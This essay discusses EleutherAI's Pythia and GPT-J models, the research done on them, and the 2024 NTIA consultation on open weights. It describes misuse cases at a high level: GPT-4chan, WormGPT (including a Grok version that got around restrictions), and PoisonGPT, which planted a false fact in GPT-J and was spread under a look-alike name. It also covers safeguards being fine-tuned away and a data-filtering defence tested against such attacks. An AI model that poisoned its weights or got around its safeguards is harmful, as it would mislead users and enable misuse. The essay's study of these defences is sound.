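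They listed the head scores used by Tigges and colleagues among the measurements with this ambiguity. Pythia's readout changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, or after roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, which overlaps with the period when the name-mover heads seemed to appear. Some of those heads may therefore have formed earlier than their scores suggest. The finding that the method stays stable later in training is better supported, because the readout had mostly settled by then. The ambiguity also matters for safety testing, because an early checkpoint may contain information that does not yet show in its answers.

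### Whether one run is typical

Most of these results come from Pythia's single training run at each size. For *PolyPythias* (2025), EleutherAI and several universities trained nine more models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each new run used different random starting weights and a different data order. Including the originals, there are ten runs per size and fifty in total.

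Accuracy on standard tests was mostly similar within each size, and models began to improve at about the same training step. In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, however, the training error suddenly spiked and performance fell. All forty runs at the smaller sizes were stable. The experiment tested no models larger than 410 million, so it gives little assurance about the single runs at 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion, where word frequency had its clearest effect.

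Runs with similar average scores also differed on many individual answers. Agreement between two models of the same size was about 0.5 for most of training, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One run therefore seems to be a fair guide to a model's overall accuracy but a poor one to its answer on a particular question.

The team also tried to predict which training runs of the 410-million-parameter model would fail, using statistics of their weights. Patterns learned from the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter models identified the two failures, but those learned from the 14-million-parameter model did not. This is weak evidence that small models can help predict failures in larger ones, because the analysis fitted counts of five training states to only ten runs. The method would not have saved much money either, since a reliable prediction needed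 at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

### Why researchers still use Pythia

Training one Pythia model at each of the eight sizes took 136,070 GPU-hours on A100 chips, including 72,300 for the 12-billion-parameter model. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, the set would cost about 272,000 dollars, not counting failed runs. Researchers who download the checkpoints avoid that expense. Repeating the pronoun experiment on the 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about 2,300 GPU-hours for the last 7% of training, instead of 33,500 for the whole run.

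Some research requires a lot of compute even when the weights are free. Running the full training text through a model takes about a third as much compute as training the model, so the memorisation studies used only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence.

Newer fully open models exist, including the OLMo series from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, but few have records of early training as detailed as Pythia's. He et al. needed many checkpoints around step 1,000, preferably from several model sizes that shared a tokenizer and data order. They rejected Olmo 3 because it had no checkpoint between the start and step 1,000 of its main training stage. TinyLlama's first checkpoint after the start came at step 5,000, and SmolLM3's checkpoints were 40,000 steps apart.

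The study also used OLMo 2, with 7 billion parameters, to see whether its results held for a model with a different design and different data. OLMo 2's readout also seemed to change most in the first few percent of training, but the pattern was not clear enough to rule out chance (p = 0.12). After that, the readout developed more gradually than Pythia's. Pythia is better for comparing model sizes while holding everything else fixed, but because its models are so similar, a result may be peculiar to Pythia. Later suites are most useful for checking whether it is.

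Pythia's records also contain at least one error. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) found that the 1-billion-parameter model's checkpoint for step 116,000 holds the wrong weights, apparently from a different run. The checkpoints on either side closely resemble each other but differ from this one. The error dates from the first upload, and Wang and colleagues excluded every measurement it affected. He and colleagues included step 116,000 among the 32 checkpoints they used for each Pythia model. The error probably doesn't affect their main result, which concerns the first 1.1% of training and also appears at two other model sizes. Outsiders could find the error because they could compare the checkpoint with its neighbours, but anyone who downloads only that checkpoint has no obvious warning.

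EleutherAI's own researchers took part in the studies of memorisation, circuits and repeated runs. The work by He and colleagues at Cambridge and by Wang and colleagues at the University of Tennessee is therefore better evidence that publication helped people outside the organisation. Developers of closed models can do the same kind of research on their own checkpoints. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues noted that most earlier work on how models change during training had used models or checkpoints that were not public.

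Closed developers can also study the further training that companies now use to make models follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out long tasks as agents. Pythia's models were trained only to predict text, and the largest is small by current standards. Researchers can use their checkpoints to study how a model comes to memorise a passage or choose a pronoun, but not how it learns to refuse a request or cheat on a task. Outsiders need checkpoints from the later training as well to study that.

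## EleutherAI's case to the US government and the risks of release

The fourth premise of EleutherAI's 2021 argument was that releasing a model's weights adds little harm. The US government took up this issue in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a public consultation on large models with downloadable weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, ran the consultation. Its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, was open until 27 March 2024. The agency counted 332 responses, including one from EleutherAI.

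### EleutherAI's comment

EleutherAI argued that restrictions on open weights would have serious drawbacks and achieve comparatively little, according to *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a summary by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that also favours openness. Beyond the benefits to research, EleutherAI argued that an organisation running its own copy of a model can set limits that suit its work, study the model's internal behaviour in use and check the training data for signs that the model is unsafe for a particular job. Open models are also cheaper to run, and a hospital can use one without sending patients' records to another company.

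Researchers can examine the training data only if the model is fully open, like GPT-J or Pythia, so that part of EleutherAI's case does little to support releasing weights alone.

Several passages on research appear in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that followed the consultation. EleutherAI wrote that open weights let people outside a few industrial laboratories work on safety, which widens the range of methods tried. It added that even Google's researchers benefit. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google, wrote in an early version of their paper on how much text language models memorise that the research would have been impossible without the Pile and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models, among which they counted GPT-J. This is strong testimony because Google had larger models of its own, but Carlini's team credited the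 public data as much as the weights.

Useful research does not settle whether a government should allow a release. For that, one has to compare what happens with public weights and without them:

net benefit of release = (research with public weights − research without them) − (harm with public weights − harm without them).

The second consideration is marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it. EleutherAI made this comparison in 2021, when it argued that dangerous groups would get a model anyway. The same comparison applies to the benefits for research. RAND, a policy research organisation, told NTIA that structured access could give users many of the benefits of public weights at less risk. If so, only the research that structured access cannot support counts in favour of release. That is still a good deal of research, because closed developers have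 not offered outsiders the access that fact editing or sparse autoencoders require.

### The objection about future models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI more capable than people, disagreed with EleutherAI about policy but much less about GPT-J. MIRI wrote in *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that current systems probably could not cause a catastrophe, and that the research outsiders do with open models was an important reason to make current ones more open. For later models, it wanted to set a precedent that developers should publish weights only if they can be confident that the weights will not cause significant harm.

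MIRI gave two reasons for putting the burden of proof on the developer. A developer cannot withdraw weights after people have downloaded them, and nobody can reliably establish what a model can do. Better prompts, added tools or further training may bring out abilities that the developer's tests missed. A company that finds such an ability in a closed model can restrict the service, but a publisher of open weights can only warn people.

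This is also a problem for using interpretability to justify a release. Suppose researchers could examine a model's internal workings and show that it lacked some dangerous ability. MIRI pointed out that someone could then fine-tune the published model to add that ability, at a fraction of the original training cost. The researchers' finding might not hold for the modified copy.

MIRI's standard asks for a level of confidence that, by MIRI's own account, no current method can supply. Applied strictly, it would block nearly every capable model, including many that would have turned out harmless. EleutherAI's approach risks the opposite error, because evidence that earlier releases did little damage is of little use in judging a model with new abilities. MIRI proposed funding alternatives that would let outside researchers keep working without direct access to the weights of more capable models.

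How soon this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted the government to license the most advanced models, used benchmark scores to estimate the gap at about a year and a half. MIRI estimated roughly two years, the time between the release of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Mistral's open-weight Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said that Meta's Llama 2 had rivalled GPT-3.5 after eight months. It seems to have counted from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, which would explain much of the difference.

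Stability AI also cited GPT-J, which it said had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2. That is a poor comparison, because OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-J came close to a mid-sized version of GPT-3, which was then about a year old. EleutherAI declined to forecast the gap. It said the main obstacle for open models was funding, which a handful of wealthy backers could withdraw at any time.

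A short gap between a closed model and an open one with the same abilities supports arguments both for and against release. Publishing the weights adds less risk if the closed model is already on sale. But a short gap also gives the government and everyone else less time to prepare between the first sign of a dangerous ability and its release in a file that anyone can copy.

### Marginal risk and the NTIA's answer

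Rishi Bommasani and other researchers at Stanford and Princeton asked NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, had set out a procedure for doing so. An analyst first names a specific threat, then assesses how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how hard the extra risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

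Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, co-wrote the paper, so it is not an outside check on EleutherAI.

NTIA adopted the idea and made it stricter. It counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater with public weights than with closed ones.
2. It is greater for large models with dangerous potential than for smaller models or other technology.
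3. It comes from future releases, over and above the weights already public.

The agency concluded in July 2024 that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor showed that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence, monitor the abilities of leading closed models for early warning and stay able to act. It accepted that open weights can advance safety research and cited examples including LEACE, the concept-erasure method that EleutherAI researchers had tested on Pythia.

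EleutherAI therefore got the policy it wanted, but for a weaker reason than it had offered. It had told NTIA that restrictions would do more harm than good, whereas NTIA found that nobody could yet say whether the risks or the benefits were larger. The agency also warned that research on released models does little to help predict the risks of later ones, so a model that poses a serious risk may already be public by the time evidence of that risk appears.

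The marginal-risk test can also become more permissive over time. Each release raises the baseline risk for judging the next, so a series of small increases could lead to a very dangerous model without any single release looking unacceptable. NTIA recognized part of this problem and wrote that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more.

### The gap in size

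Biden's order concerned "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. NTIA treated 10 billion as the lower limit. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, and fourteen of the sixteen Pythia models have fewer than 10 billion. The other two have 12 billion, but nothing suggests that they could perform such tasks.

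Most research on GPT-J and Pythia shows what researchers can do with small models that are already public, which a rule for future large models would not remove. Under NTIA's conditions, that research is therefore not evidence of a marginal benefit from larger open models. To use it against such a rule, EleutherAI has to show that small models are an inadequate substitute for larger ones.

The Pythia results on memorisation and arithmetic partly support the claim that safety researchers need access to large models, because the behaviour of the smallest models often did not predict that of the largest. But the same results make it harder to approve the release of a large model, because a developer cannot rely on tests of a small model to rule out a dangerous ability in a large one.

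Size is also a poor guide to harm. The clearest marginal risk NTIA identified came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with 860 million parameters, about a seventh as many as GPT-J. Offenders used it and modified versions of it to make sexual images of children. NTIA judged that open image models had increased this risk beyond what closed models and older software posed. The premise that release adds little harm was false in that case, though it may or may not hold for text models.

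### How people misused GPT-J

GPT-J was trained only to predict text and had no safeguards against misuse. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned it on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a forum known for racist abuse. He then used bots running the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to post more than 30,000 messages on the board without telling users that a program had written them. He also published the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which later blocked downloads. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning the experiment.

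The bots added more abuse to an already abusive board, and no wider harm came to light. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 prohibited hateful content, and the company could have closed Kilcher's account. He could have used GPT-2 or one of EleutherAI's earlier models instead, probably with less convincing results, so the difference GPT-J made was mostly that the abuse was better written.

WormGPT, a chatbot reportedly built on GPT-J, is closer to the kind of harm that worries governments. Its developer was selling it on a hacking forum when the security company SlashNext described it in July 2023. SlashNext asked it for an email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice and found the result persuasive. The service closed in August after press coverage. It is unclear how much fraud its customers committed, and the link to GPT-J is based on the developer's own account.

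Criminals soon had alternatives to GPT-J. In 2025 another security company, Cato Networks, examined newer chatbots sold under the WormGPT name. One used Mixtral, and another used xAI's Grok through xAI's own online service, with instructions that got around Grok's restrictions. The Grok chatbot is good evidence that a closed model can serve the same purpose. However, xAI can cut off a customer it catches, while EleutherAI cannot stop anyone from running GPT-J.

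OpenAI made a similar point to NTIA. It said it had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its models, and that it could not have done so if they had run the models on their own computers. NTIA noted that these hackers had also used closed models when open ones were available. NTIA thought open weights might add most to near-term cyber risk through phishing and similar deception.

In July 2023, the French start-up Mithril Security published PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which it used the fact-editing method ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. It uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. The model performed almost as well as the original on a standard benchmark, so that test alone would not have exposed the change. Mithril had a commercial interest in the result because it was developing a product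 to prove where a model came from, but the weakness was real. Research on GPT-J had produced a method that could be used to correct a model's facts or to corrupt them unnoticed.

These cases support the fourth premise fairly well for GPT-J itself. The known damage was small, and people could have done much of it with other tools. But the people known to have misused GPT-J were a video maker and a small-time seller of criminal software. Neither was likely to train a comparable model from scratch, and the 2021 argument had largely ignored such people.

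### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned to predict text, by training it to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can undo this training. NTIA cited a study in which researchers removed the safeguards from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. MIRI saw promise in "self-destructing" models, which developers train to be hard to fine-tune for particular dangerous tasks. It said this technique might make it safe to release models that lacked dangerous abilities to begin with.

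EleutherAI later tried a simpler method with the same aim. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, including Biderman and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, filtered the training data to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They searched the data for suspicious terms, then used a small language model to classify the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

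Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, the size of the second-largest Pythia model, on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on multiple-choice questions used as a stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge, but showed no decline in other abilities.

The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods the team tested.

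The attack was still cheap in computing terms. At six operations per parameter for each token, it took

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An A100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need a little over a day to train the model on 300 million tokens, which costs about 55 dollars at two dollars an hour. An attacker would find it harder to collect that much relevant text and know which of it to trust. Filtering should therefore hinder an amateur more than a state programme with its own biologists and documents.

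Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing facts in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use them. The researchers concluded that developers need other defences too. This limit matters more now that models routinely search the web and work as agents.

Filtering would have done little about the known misuse of GPT-J. Writing an abusive post or a fraudulent email takes fluency but no specialised knowledge, and a developer cannot filter out the ability to write persuasively without ruining the model. No one can apply filtering to weights that are already public, either. It is best suited to threats that depend on specialised knowledge, such as the biological weapons that both NTIA and MIRI discussed.

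*Deep Ignorance* also marks a change in EleutherAI's case. In 2021, EleutherAI argued that release added little harm because others would build the same models. By 2025, its researchers were looking for ways to make a release less dangerous, which implies that some future releases would be dangerous enough to need such measures.

### Policy and opinion after the consultation

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, his administration promised to encourage open-source and open-weight models and said developers should decide whether to release their weights. Safety research was a small part of its case for open models, which rested mainly on their value to start-ups, businesses and academic research, and on their potential to make American technology a global standard.

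The evidence NTIA had relied on was becoming outdated. In July 2024 the agency wrote that no existing model gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on its closed model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. They were also Chinese, which strengthens NTIA's argument that restrictions would not remove the risks if other countries kept publishing comparable models.

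OpenAI made the marginal-risk comparison before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its staff fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with other open-weight models. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3 and added little to what other open models could already do. EleutherAI had offered no such test for GPT-J, only an argument about who else could build a similar model. However, OpenAI was judging its own release and could test only the attacks its staff thought of.

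EleutherAI's founders and leaders have also come to hold different views. Biderman has continued to defend open models while working on safeguards for them. Connor Leahy, who made the case for release in 2021, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and has since campaigned for international limits on the most advanced AI. He had also been cautious in 2019, when he built a copy of GPT-2 and announced that he would publish it, but then changed his mind.

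Leahy can hold his later position without regretting GPT-J. The 2021 argument made an exception for models of unprecedented size, and GPT-J and Pythia would fall far below a limit on the most advanced systems. GPT-J took an estimated 1.5 × 10²² operations to train. Biden's order had required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, nearly 7,000 times as many.
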